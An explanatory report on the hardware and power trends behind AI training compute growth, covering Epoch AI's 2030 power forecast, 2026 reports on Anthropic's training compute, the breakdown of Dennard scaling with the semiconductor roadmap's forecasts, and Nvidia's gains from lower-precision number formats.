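# The hidden trends that AI scaling depends on, and which of them could break

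## What has to keep improving for AI training to keep growing?

AI scaling is the practice of training AI models with more and more computing power. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its 2025 study *AI in 2030* that this total has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 for the largest models. That is faster than mobile phone adoption, which doubled each year at its fastest, and genome sequencing, which grew 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 report on whether the pace could last until 2030.

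Training compute is growing because companies are buying more chips, each new chip is faster than the last, and training runs are getting longer. Growth also depends on changes that get less attention, including numbers stored in fewer bits, faster memory, better links between chips and a larger supply of electricity. If one of these trends stops, the others have to speed up or training compute will grow more slowly.

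### Chips, clusters and the stages of training

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them. It usually starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts what comes next at every point in a batch of text. The training software compares the predictions with the real text and shifts each number slightly to improve the next predictions. This cycle repeats over trillions of words. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks such as science problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means using a model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question.

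Training is mostly multiplication and addition. An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, such as a GPU from Nvidia or a TPU from Google. Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator when Epoch AI wrote its 2024 report, performs about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, on 16-bit numbers. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would have needed more than 1,200 years. Developers therefore connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster and divide the work among them.

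### The identity behind the growth

Four quantities fix the training compute of any run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × duration

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations it can do per second when nothing delays it. Utilisation is the share of a cluster's total peak that goes into useful training work. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory, wait for each other, or sit idle during repairs.

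Epoch AI's figures for Llama 3.1 405B show how the formula works. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or about 6.2 million seconds. At their peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, those chips would have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual total of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies a utilisation of roughly 40%.

Because the factors in the identity multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too, and any growth in training compute must come from at least one of them. The identity holds by definition, so it can't predict that growth on its own. Raising one factor can lower another. Adding chips to a cluster raises the first factor but can reduce utilisation, since more chips exchange more messages and have more parts that can fail.

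Training compute can keep growing at its usual rate only if certain components and inputs steadily improve. Each of these improvements is an enabling trend, and eight of them contribute to the four factors.

| Enabling trend | Factor it feeds | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric precision | Peak FLOP/s per chip | Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits, so a chip can multiply more of them each second |
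| Memory | Utilisation | Faster memory spares the arithmetic circuits from waiting for data |
| Links between chips | Utilisation, number of chips | Faster links let more chips work on one model without idling |
| Yield and packaging | Number of chips, peak FLOP/s per chip | Factories discard fewer chips, and several chips and memory stacks can act as one large device |
| Power | Number of chips | New supply and more efficient chips let a site run more arithmetic |
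| Reliability | Utilisation, duration | Fewer failures mean less idle time and less repeated work |
| Run length | Duration | The same cluster does more work if it has more days |
| Spending | Number of chips | A larger budget buys or rents more of everything |

### How a trend breaks, and why nobody may notice

A trend breaks when its rate of improvement falls permanently or goes into reverse. Physical limits are sometimes the cause. For decades, chip makers relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that power per unit of chip area stays constant if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together. The rule stopped holding in the mid-2000s. Progress can continue after such a failure, but it has to come from other improvements and usually costs more.

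Developers can make some improvements only a limited number of times. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's peak speed once, but the next doubling requires a way to train with 4-bit numbers, and few further reductions are possible after that. Run length is also limited, though less strictly. Epoch AI thought runs of more than a year unlikely, because methods improve so quickly that a laboratory would rather start again with better ones than finish a long run with old ones.

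A trend can also break when the technology is sound but supply falls short. If demand outgrows what factories or power stations can deliver, a price that had been falling for years can start to rise. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI identified two such constraints in making AI chips: advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one device, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator. If chip prices rise 25%, a fixed budget buys a fifth fewer chips. Unlike the other breaks, shortages can be resolved, though slowly if they require construction. Epoch AI estimated in the same report that a large expansion of the power supply would take three to five years.

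Any of these breaks can go unnoticed. In an invented example, training compute quadruples every year because the number of chips doubles, peak speed per chip rises 1.6-fold and runs get 1.25 times longer, while utilisation stays constant (2 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 4). If the yearly gain in chip speed then falls from 1.6-fold to 1.25-fold, the developer can keep training compute quadrupling by increasing the number of chips 2.56-fold each year instead of doubling it. A chart of training compute would show a straight line through the year of the break, but the hardware bill and power demand would rise above the old trend by a widening margin. After three years, the developer would need more than twice as many chips as the old trend would have required.

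Real developers have had several such reserves. Epoch AI projected that the world's installed AI computing capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the largest training runs. Those runs could outpace capacity only by using a growing share of the world's chips. Both that share and the number of days of training in a year have upper limits, so the factors that most easily make up for a broken trend tend to offer only finite gains.

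### A worked example: the 6-gigawatt forecast

A calculation in Epoch AI's 2024 report shows how much can depend on such trends. The report estimated how much electrical power the largest training run of 2030 would need. Epoch AI expected that run to use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

The starting point was the power demand of the Llama cluster. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, or 1,700 watts including its share of the networking, ordinary processors, cooling and power distribution. At that rate, the cluster's 16,000 H100s needed about 27 megawatts (MW). If nothing improved, a run 5,000 times larger would need 5,000 times the power, or 135 gigawatts (GW).

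Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power that training needs. The arithmetic that chips perform per watt had risen about 28% a year from 2010 to 2024, and six more years at that rate would make training about 4 times as efficient. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again. Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, which by 2030 would make them about 3 times as long, spreading the same work over roughly 216 days instead of 72. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24 (4 × 2 × 3). Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives a little over 200, and multiplying that by 27 MW gives about 6 GW.

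Power demand is the number of chips times the watts each one needs. This equals training compute divided by the product of FLOP/s per watt, utilisation and duration, which is why the division is valid. More efficient chips and 8-bit numbers raise FLOP/s per watt, and longer training runs increase duration. The factor of 24 leaves out utilisation, so it assumes that a cluster drawing hundreds of times as much power as Meta's would keep utilisation just as high. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30%, the power needed would rise by a third, to about 7.5 GW.

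The table shows what happens to the 2030 run if an improvement fails to arrive at all while the others turn up on schedule.

| What fails | Remaining divisor | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | about 6 GW |
| 8-bit numbers | 12 | about 11 GW |
| Longer runs | 8 | about 17 GW |
| Chip efficiency | 6 | about 22 GW |
| All of them | 1 | 135 GW |

These differences are large compared with the supply that Epoch AI thought feasible. It expected single sites of 2 to 5 GW by 2030. For a network of data centres spread across the United States and working on one model, its central estimate was about 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. The base case of 6 GW is below that central estimate, but each of the single failures would require more. And 135 GW is more than the 90 GW that Epoch AI projected for all American data centres in 2030, including those not used for AI.

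A developer with 6 GW and no efficiency improvements would train a smaller model rather than build a 135 GW cluster. The training run would be about 200 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, instead of 5,000 times. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, that puts the 2030 run a little over two years behind schedule. The delay is milder than the raw gigawatts suggest because most of the forecast growth comes from building 200 times as much power capacity for a single run, not from efficiency. That buildout is also an enabling trend, and perhaps the most demanding one.

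Longer training runs could also hide a shortfall elsewhere. The same report noted that a 5 GW campus might still manage 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the run lasted more than 300 days. Someone who looked only at the size of the finished model would see that the forecast had been met, but not that the run had taken most of a year.

Epoch AI's forecast reflects the time it was made, when most attention was on pretraining and the size of a single run seemed the natural measure of scale.

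### Where scale stands at the end of 2026

That measure has since become harder to interpret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) passed on to LessWrong readers in *backslashN's Shortform*.

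10²⁶ FLOP is only two and a half times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than two years older. The identity implies that, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, about 29,000 H100s drawing roughly 50 MW could do this much computation in 100 days.

Outsiders had assumed that leading models used more compute. Four days before Anthropic's statement, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated them with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both figures can be right, since Sacks was describing leading models in general and Anthropic only "most" of its own. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's wording allows its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, the statement is evidence against the idea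 that each advance in ability requires a proportionally larger training run.

Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, he said this progress has been fast enough to dominate recent gains, and that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He added that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and reinforcement learning all use it.

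The two halves of that position are consistent if "scaling" covers more than one big pretraining run. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). According to figures in 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's internal index of general capability (137 against 149). Kaplan credits reinforcement learning for gains like o3's. That stage needs its own compute, much of it to generate the attempts the model learns from.

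Serving customers also takes a large share of compute. Epoch AI expected a model's lifetime inference to use about as much compute as its training. Experiments need compute too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) explains that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful for research only when researchers have experiments worth running. One model he uses, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, doubling research compute alone speeds progress up by about 37%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents are a modelling choice and could be quite wrong. AI now does some of the research labour, which also uses compute. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research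 compute, according to a company estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

This partly explains how a company whose individual runs are mostly modest could spend nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, the figure given in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). It also bears on the objection that enabling trends stop mattering if most progress comes from algorithms. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the most valuable algorithmic advances put more compute to use, and that some evidence suggests finding them takes compute too, though it conceded that this was a key uncertainty. Kaplan's figures weaken the argument for ever-larger single runs but not the argument about research compute, which his own remark on the importance of compute supports.

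Which breaks would hurt most depends on how a laboratory uses its chips. Long runs, high reliability and fast links across a whole site matter mainly when tens of thousands of chips must work in step on one model for months. A laboratory that runs hundreds of separate experiments on a few hundred chips each can tolerate slow links between experiments, and a failed chip spoils only one of them. Memory, numeric precision, packaging and power matter in both cases, because every experiment, every round of reinforcement learning and every answer to a customer depends on them.

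## How did Dennard scaling fail, and who saw it coming?

Power has already caused one well-documented break in a computing trend. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, chip makers relied on Dennard scaling to limit heat as they made transistors smaller, faster and more numerous.

Dennard's scaling rule dates from 1970, when IBM wanted a memory chip that would cost about a thousandth as much per bit as the main memory of the day. Critchlow (1999) recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that his department took on the project, which needed transistors a fifth of the usual length. He and Robert Dennard decided to shrink a transistor they already understood instead of designing a new one. Within days, Dennard and a colleague, Fritz Gaensslen, had worked out how everything else about the transistor would have to change as it shrank.

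### Why smaller transistors ran no hotter

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows through a channel in the silicon when the voltage on an electrode above it, the gate, is high enough. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Switching on and off fills and empties a small store of charge, which costs energy and gives off heat:

power per area = transistors per area × C × V² × f

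Here C is the capacitance of each transistor and its wiring (the charge they store per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of times the transistor switches each second.

Suppose engineers shrink every length by a factor of κ (kappa), including the thickness of the insulator, and lower the voltage by the same factor. Each transistor then covers 1/κ² of its old area, so κ² times as many fit in the same space. Capacitance depends on area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by a factor of κ. The time a transistor takes to switch is C × V divided by the current. Capacitance, voltage and current each fall by a factor of κ, so the switching time does too, and f can rise by the same factor.

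| Quantity | If voltage shrinks too | If voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | κ² | κ² |
| Capacitance (C) | 1/κ | 1/κ |
| Voltage squared (V²) | 1/κ² | 1 |
| Switching rate (f) | κ | κ |
| Power per area | 1 | κ² |

A new generation of chip technology usually cuts lengths to about 0.7 of their previous size, which makes κ about 1.4 and κ² about 2. Power per area therefore stays constant if the voltage falls by the same factor as the lengths, and doubles every generation if the voltage doesn't fall. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) also projected this doubling in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, with a fourfold rise over two generations at constant voltage. In the simplest theory, circuits at a fixed voltage would speed up by more than κ and run even hotter, but Critchlow points out that electrons in a small transistor reach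 a maximum speed, which limits the speedup.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, tested the rule with κ = 5. They made transistors with insulators 100 nanometres (nm) thick and others with insulators 20 nm thick. After dividing the voltages and currents by five, they found that the two sets behaved almost identically. A chip built from the smaller transistors could hold 25 times as many circuits, each five times as fast, yet the researchers concluded that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

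### What chip makers did in practice

Chip makers never followed the rule exactly. According to Critchlow, they kept shrinking transistors for at least 15 years while leaving the supply at 5 volts. They did this because other chips in the same computers ran on 5 volts, customers had invested heavily in 5-volt parts, and connecting parts that ran on different voltages was awkward.

Chips got hotter, as the right-hand column of the table predicts, and the industry's first power crisis came in the 1980s. The remedy was to replace NMOS circuits, many of which draw current even when idle, with CMOS circuits, which draw current mainly while switching. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, puts the power saving at roughly tenfold, enough to keep the supply at 5 volts through four generations, until the mid-1990s. Once designers had moved to CMOS,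 they could not repeat the gain.

Voltage then fell roughly in proportion to feature size, reaching about 1.3 volts by the 130 nm generation of the early 2000s (each generation is named after a length on the chip). That should have held power density steady, but designers were also raising clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, faster than transistors were improving. They did this by splitting the processor's work into shorter steps, so that the processor did less in each cycle.

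Figures from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint effort by chip makers, suppliers and researchers to plan 15 years ahead, show the size of this effect. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), clock speed had historically doubled each generation, with faster transistors contributing a factor of 1.4 and shorter steps another 1.4. Supply voltage had fallen to 0.85 of its previous value each generation, compared with the ideal of 0.7. With those figures, the formula gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or almost exactly 2.

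So power density was doubling every generation while Dennard scaling supposedly held. Horowitz and colleagues found a 30-fold rise between the mid-1980s and 2005. The industry could tolerate this because early processors had used only a few watts, and better cooling handled the additional heat for a while. By 2001 there was much less room for power to increase. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) allowed 130 watts for a high-performance processor with a heat sink.

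### The voltage that could not keep falling

Supply voltage stopped falling because threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor switches on, stopped falling. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold because the current through a transistor that is on depends on the difference between the two.

In the 1974 paper, current rises with the square of the gap between the supply and threshold voltages. If a designer cuts the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 volts and leaves the threshold at 0.3 volts, the gap narrows from 0.7 to 0.4 volts, the current drops to a third and the transistor takes about twice as long to switch. Modern transistors slow down somewhat less. To save power without losing speed, the designer has to lower both voltages.

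A lower threshold makes the transistor leak, because no transistor is ever completely off. Heat gives the electrons in silicon a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that the gate puts in their way. The leakage current follows an exponential law:

leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage / S), where S = n × (kT/q) × 2.3

In this formula, S is the cut in threshold voltage that increases leakage tenfold, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, q is the charge of an electron, and n is a number somewhat above 1 that is higher when the gate controls the channel less well. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts (mV), so S can't be less than about 60 mV. S is larger in real chips, which run hot. Dennard and colleagues equated a tenfold difference in leakage with about 100 mV of threshold voltage.

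The term kT/q contains no length, so shrinking a transistor doesn't change it. Reducing the current tenfold still takes about 100 mV of gate voltage, and each cut in threshold voltage leaves room for fewer of these reductions before the gate reaches zero volts. The larger transistor in the 1974 paper had a threshold of about 2 volts, which on paper leaves room for 20, far more than any circuit needs. The scaled-down version had a threshold of 0.4 volts, which leaves room for four. Shrinking it further by a factor of 1.4 would lower the threshold to 0.29 volts and multiply leakage about 14-fold. One more such shrink would lower it to 0.2 volts and multiply leakage another six- or sevenfold. Each shrink also doubles the number of leaking transistors per unit area.

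Horowitz and colleagues explain that designers choose the threshold voltage to minimise total power at a given speed, and that at the best threshold, leakage uses about 30% as much power as switching. Lowering the threshold further adds more leakage power than it saves in switching power. According to Dennard and colleagues, high-performance processors reached this point in the 90 nm generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Cutting the threshold and supply voltages again would have raised total power for the same performance.

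Dennard scaling also makes the insulator under the gate thinner each generation, and by 2001 it was less than 2 nm thick. At that thickness, electrons pass through it by quantum tunnelling, which increases steeply as the layer gets thinner. In 2007 Intel addressed this by bringing into production an insulator with a higher dielectric constant ("high-k"), which gives the gate the same control over the channel with a physically thicker layer. But a new insulator doesn't change kT/q, so the threshold voltage still couldn't be scaled down.

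### Clock speeds stalled while transistor counts rose

Intel began selling a 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) Pentium 4 in late 2004 and cancelled the 4 GHz version. Twelve years later, fast desktop processors still ran at around 4 GHz. Transistors kept shrinking, so designers had more of them in each new generation, but they could no longer run them much faster.

One answer was to put several processor cores on a chip. ITRS had explained the advantage in 2001. Two cores running at half the clock speed can do as much work as one at full speed, if the work divides evenly between them. If the slower clock also allows half the voltage, the power is 2 × C × (V/2)² × (f/2), a quarter of the original. Real chips can't save that much, because a supply of half a volt is too close to the threshold voltage. Even so, Dennard and colleagues calculated that with a modest cut in voltage, a 32 nm chip could hold four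 times as many processors as a 65 nm chip on the same total power, with each running about 32% faster. They assumed that manufacturers would learn to control variation in threshold voltage between transistors.

Specialised circuits were the other answer. ITRS noted in 2001 that hardware built for a single task could be up to 10,000 times as power-efficient as a general-purpose processor. The plan for networking chips in ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) assumed that the number of cores would rise by 40% a year and clock speed by only 5%, giving 29 times as many cores after ten years, each about 1.6 times as fast. More cores alone still couldn't deliver enough performance within the chip's 30-watt limit, so the plan added specialised engines.

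AI accelerators rely heavily on this approach. The arithmetic of training splits into pieces unusually well, so an accelerator can spread it over thousands of small units running at a moderate clock speed.

The workaround used more energy than Dennard scaling would have. Under Dennard scaling, the energy of one operation, C × V², falls by κ³, or about 2.8-fold, per generation. With a new generation every two years, arithmetic per watt would rise by 68% a year. Shrinking at a fixed voltage reduces the energy only by κ, which gives 19% a year. Epoch AI measured 28% a year from 2010 to 2024, much closer to the lower figure, and some of that gain must have come from better circuit design or small further cuts in voltage. Over a decade, 68% a year compounds to about 180-fold and 28% a year to 12-fold. AI developers have had to make up the difference with more electricity. They also have to deliver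 it to each chip as a current of hundreds of amperes, because supplies are still at around 1 volt.

### The warnings, from 1974 to 2001

The first warning appeared in the 1974 paper that set out the rule. Dennard and colleagues reported that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired", referring to the current that flows below the threshold voltage. They considered cooling the chip in proportion to its shrinkage, which would fix the problem in principle, but found that this would upset the rest of the scaling. They wrote that designers of chips running at room temperature and above would have to accept the problem.

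They were concerned about leakage because it drains the small charge that stores each bit in the memory cells they had in mind. They didn't discuss leakage as a source of heat in processors, and with thresholds of 0.4 volts or more they had little reason to.

Two decades later, in 1995, Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for scaling transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not scale and discussed tunnelling through the gate insulator, but judged that both problems would stay manageable until 2004. That was a very good estimate, since leakage became a large part of total power in the 90 nm generation, which reached the market at about that time. The guidelines did not describe what would come after 2004.

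By 1999 leading chips ran at a supply voltage of 1.8 volts. Critchlow wrote that year that the transistors' threshold voltage does not scale well once the supply drops below about 1.5 volts, so the limit was roughly one generation away. His tone was calm. Designers had learned to build fast circuits from leakier transistors, and he expected them to keep finding compromises.

Intel's engineers were more alarmed. In 1999 Shekhar Borkar and Fred Pollack pointed out that processors already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a hot plate. In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, who later became Intel's chief executive, told a chip-design conference that on existing trends processors would reach the power density of a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and that of the sun's surface by about 2015. He meant that designers would have to change course, since nobody would build such a chip. But Intel had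 launched the Pentium 4, which was designed for high clock speeds, less than three months earlier, and it kept raising the chip's clock speed for nearly four more years.

The ITRS roadmap, the closest thing to an official view, set yearly targets for hundreds of measurements and coloured a target red if nobody knew a manufacturable way to reach it. Engineers called the red entries in the near future the "Red Brick Wall". *A high-level view* (Gargini and Doering, 2002), by the roadmap's chairman and one of its vice-chairmen, explained that the targets for gate insulator thickness were red from 2005 because further thinning required a satisfactory high-k material. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, wrote in his slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), that low-power chips would need high-k insulators in 2005 and high-performance chips in 2007 or later. Intel released processors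 with high-k insulators in 2007.

That is an impressive forecast, but the timing of the wall was less certain. The 1999 edition had put it at 2005, and ITRS moved it to 2003 in the 2001 edition because companies were shrinking transistors ahead of schedule.

In the same edition, the planners still hoped to push the threshold voltage much lower. The device table in Kahng's slides has the threshold of high-performance transistors falling from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 volts in 2007 and 0.003 volts in 2013. The planners projected that leakage would rise 100-fold by 2007 and 1,000-fold by 2016. They accepted this because they wanted transistors to keep getting 17% faster every year.

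### Clock-speed forecasts that kept coming down

The 2001 edition of the ITRS roadmap projected clock speeds of 6.7 GHz for 2007 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, which ITRS considered restrained. Kahng said in a 2002 talk that clock speed could no longer double every generation, so his group had made the first of several cuts to the projected growth rate.

| Source of the figure | Growth in clock speed per year | Time to double |
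|---|---|---|
| Trend before 2001 | 41% | 2 years |
| 2001 edition, 2001 to 2005 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 2001 edition, after 2005 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 2007 edition | 8% | 9 years |
| Likely figure for 2013 onwards | 4% | 18 years |

The 2001 edition's two rates average to a doubling about every three years up to 2010. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Kahng's 2013 review of the roadmap's methods, gives the figures for later editions. The 2007 edition restarted the projection at 4.7 GHz and allowed at most a 1.25-fold increase per generation. Growth of 8% a year gives 9.4 GHz in 2016, which is a third of the earlier figure but still more than twice what desktop processors reached.

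The 2001 figures were also hard to reconcile. ITRS projected that between 2001 and 2016 the spacing of lines on a processor would shrink from 150 to 22 nm, putting about 46 times as many transistors in the same area and cutting the capacitance of each to about a seventh. Voltage would fall from 1.1 to 0.4 volts, cutting V² to 0.13 of its 2001 value, while clock speed would rise 17-fold. Multiplied together, these changes increase power per area 15-fold, before counting leakage. But ITRS expected processors to stay the same size and the power they could use to rise only 2.2-fold, from 130 to 288 watts.

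In the same edition, ITRS estimated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed their power limits more than 20-fold by 2016. But its three reasons why clock speed could not keep doubling as it had were all about timing: clock pulses can't be too short, splitting work into ever smaller steps brings diminishing returns, and some basic operations need a minimum time. It discussed power under another heading on the same page. Kahng's group did not build a fixed power limit, about 130 watts per chip, into its model of clock speed until 2007.

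Kahng's slides include a more pessimistic scenario from the roadmap's 2000 update, labelled as the case without innovation, in which clock speed doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 0.6 GHz in 1999, it gives 1.7 GHz for 2005 and 4.8 GHz for 2014. The 2014 figure is close to what happened, but partly by luck, because the scenario was far too low for 2005, when processors had reached 3.8 GHz, and its growth after that was too fast.

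### Were the roadmap's numbers forecasts at all?

People who worked on the roadmap could reply that its numbers were targets. ITRS warned in 2001 that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every figure as sure to come true. It was meant to show equipment makers and researchers what the industry would need for progress to continue. It described its headline targets as a business incentive to balance technical groups' tendency to become conservative.

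Some exaggeration was deliberate. Kahng wrote in a second paper from 2002, *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks*, that messages to suppliers need "some built-in overshoot", so the roadmap should date each requirement a year before the industry needs it. Clock speeds in real products were already flattening by the 2007 revision, but Kahng recalled that the group avoided forecasting zero growth because doing so might have stalled innovation that other kinds of chips needed.

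This reply explains part of the error, and it is a good reason not to read the tables as the private beliefs of the 839 experts who worked on the 2001 edition. But an overshoot of one year is far too small to account for the miss. A fast desktop processor in 2016 ran at 4 GHz, the 2001 edition's figure for 2004, so the schedule was off by 12 years. IBM's mainframe processors, among the fastest on sale, ran at about 5 GHz, a speed the edition had projected by 2005. ITRS also invited people to read its figures as forecasts. The 2001 edition's foreword says the document "predicts the main trends" of the next 15 years, and the text describes the dates in its tables as best current estimates.

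The targets also affected plans for future transistors. According to ITRS, the roadmap's device planners had treated past clock-speed trends as a requirement, which led to the very thin insulators and high leakage in their tables. When Kahng's group lowered the growth of clock speed to 8% a year in 2007, the planners could lower their target for growth in transistor speed from 17% to 13% a year, which made leakage easier to control. By 2011 they had found that even 13% was too much. For several years, the industry had been asking researchers for transistors that were faster than processors could use and that leaked more as a result.

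### The mechanism, the date and the consequences

The industry foresaw some parts of Dennard scaling's failure better than others. Engineers understood the mechanism from the start, and no later discovery about leakage surprised them.

The date was harder to predict, and earlier predictions of such limits had often been wrong. When Dennard presented his group's work in 1972 and said the insulator would have to be 20 nm thick, he heard laughter in the audience. Many engineers then thought 100 nm was close to the practical limit, according to his recollection in Critchlow's history. By 2001 manufacturers were making insulators less than 2 nm thick. Engineers who had watched this happen had good reason to doubt the next predicted limit, and the estimates that proved accurate, which gave dates of 2004 and 2005, looked much like earlier ones that had failed.

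ITRS explained that a red target could mean either that the industry would probably reach it late, by some method still unknown, or that the industry would never reach it. The colour didn't distinguish between the two. The gate insulator turned out to be the first kind of problem and the near-zero threshold voltage the second. There was a physical reason to expect this, since engineers can replace an insulator but can't change the thermal voltage, kT/q, without cooling the chip.

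The industry predicted the shift to multiple cores better than it predicted clock speeds. In 2001 ITRS expected processors to have several cores from the 130 nm generation onwards, with the number doubling each generation, and specialised engines to take over work from general-purpose ones. This is broadly what happened, but planners did not foresee how completely clock speed would stall, and so how much would depend on these other changes. Programs written for a single fast processor no longer sped up much with each new chip, and programmers had to divide the work among several cores to get the benefit. By 2009 ITRS was calling for greater investment in software, because many-core chips could not otherwise use the capacity they had.

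## How much speed has come from using fewer bits per number?

When Dennard scaling failed, chip makers lost their main way of reducing the energy used by each operation. They have made up part of the loss by using fewer bits per number. In 2012 Nvidia's chips did AI arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and its current chips can do it on 4-bit numbers. This has increased the peak speed of a single chip more than any other change since 2012, but few bits are left to remove.

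### What the bits store and what they cost

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent and the rest hold the fraction:

value = ±1.fraction × 2^exponent

More exponent bits widen the range between the largest and smallest numbers a format can hold. More fraction bits put neighbouring numbers closer together.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
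|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| FP4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. It stores 3, for example, as 1.5 × 2¹.

Using fewer bits per number reduces circuit area, energy use and data movement at the same time. A circuit multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the number of digits. FP32 has 24 binary digits to multiply (23 stored digits and an implicit leading 1), which requires 576 small products. FP16 has 11 digits and requires 121 products, about a fifth as many. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023), lists circuit areas that fit this rule: 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit multiplier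 and 1,640 for a 16-bit one. The energy per multiplication falls from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its bits, but fetching a number from main memory takes more energy than multiplying it, so there is more to save. Fetching 32 bits takes 640 picojoules. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed instead of quadrupling it, partly because the wires that feed the multipliers carry a fixed number of bits per cycle.

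### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Dally's slides show the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip rising from 3.9 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100, about 1,000-fold in ten years. Merritt, in Nvidia's account of the talk, *Heeding Huang's Law*, specifies that these figures are for inference. In a Singapore lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) extended the comparison to Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and put the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years.

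| Source of the gain | 10 years to the H100 | 12 years to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× (implied by the total) |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 2× |
| Two chips sold as one | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

A thousandfold gain is ten doublings. Changes in number format accounted for four of them, and smaller transistors for little more than one. Without the format changes, peak speed would have grown by about 50% a year instead of doubling each year.

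The gain from complex instructions can't be repeated. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5, so older chips spent 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. Newer chips reduce this overhead with instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers, doing 128 or more operations at once. According to Dally's lecture, the overhead was down to about 11% by 2026, so eliminating it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

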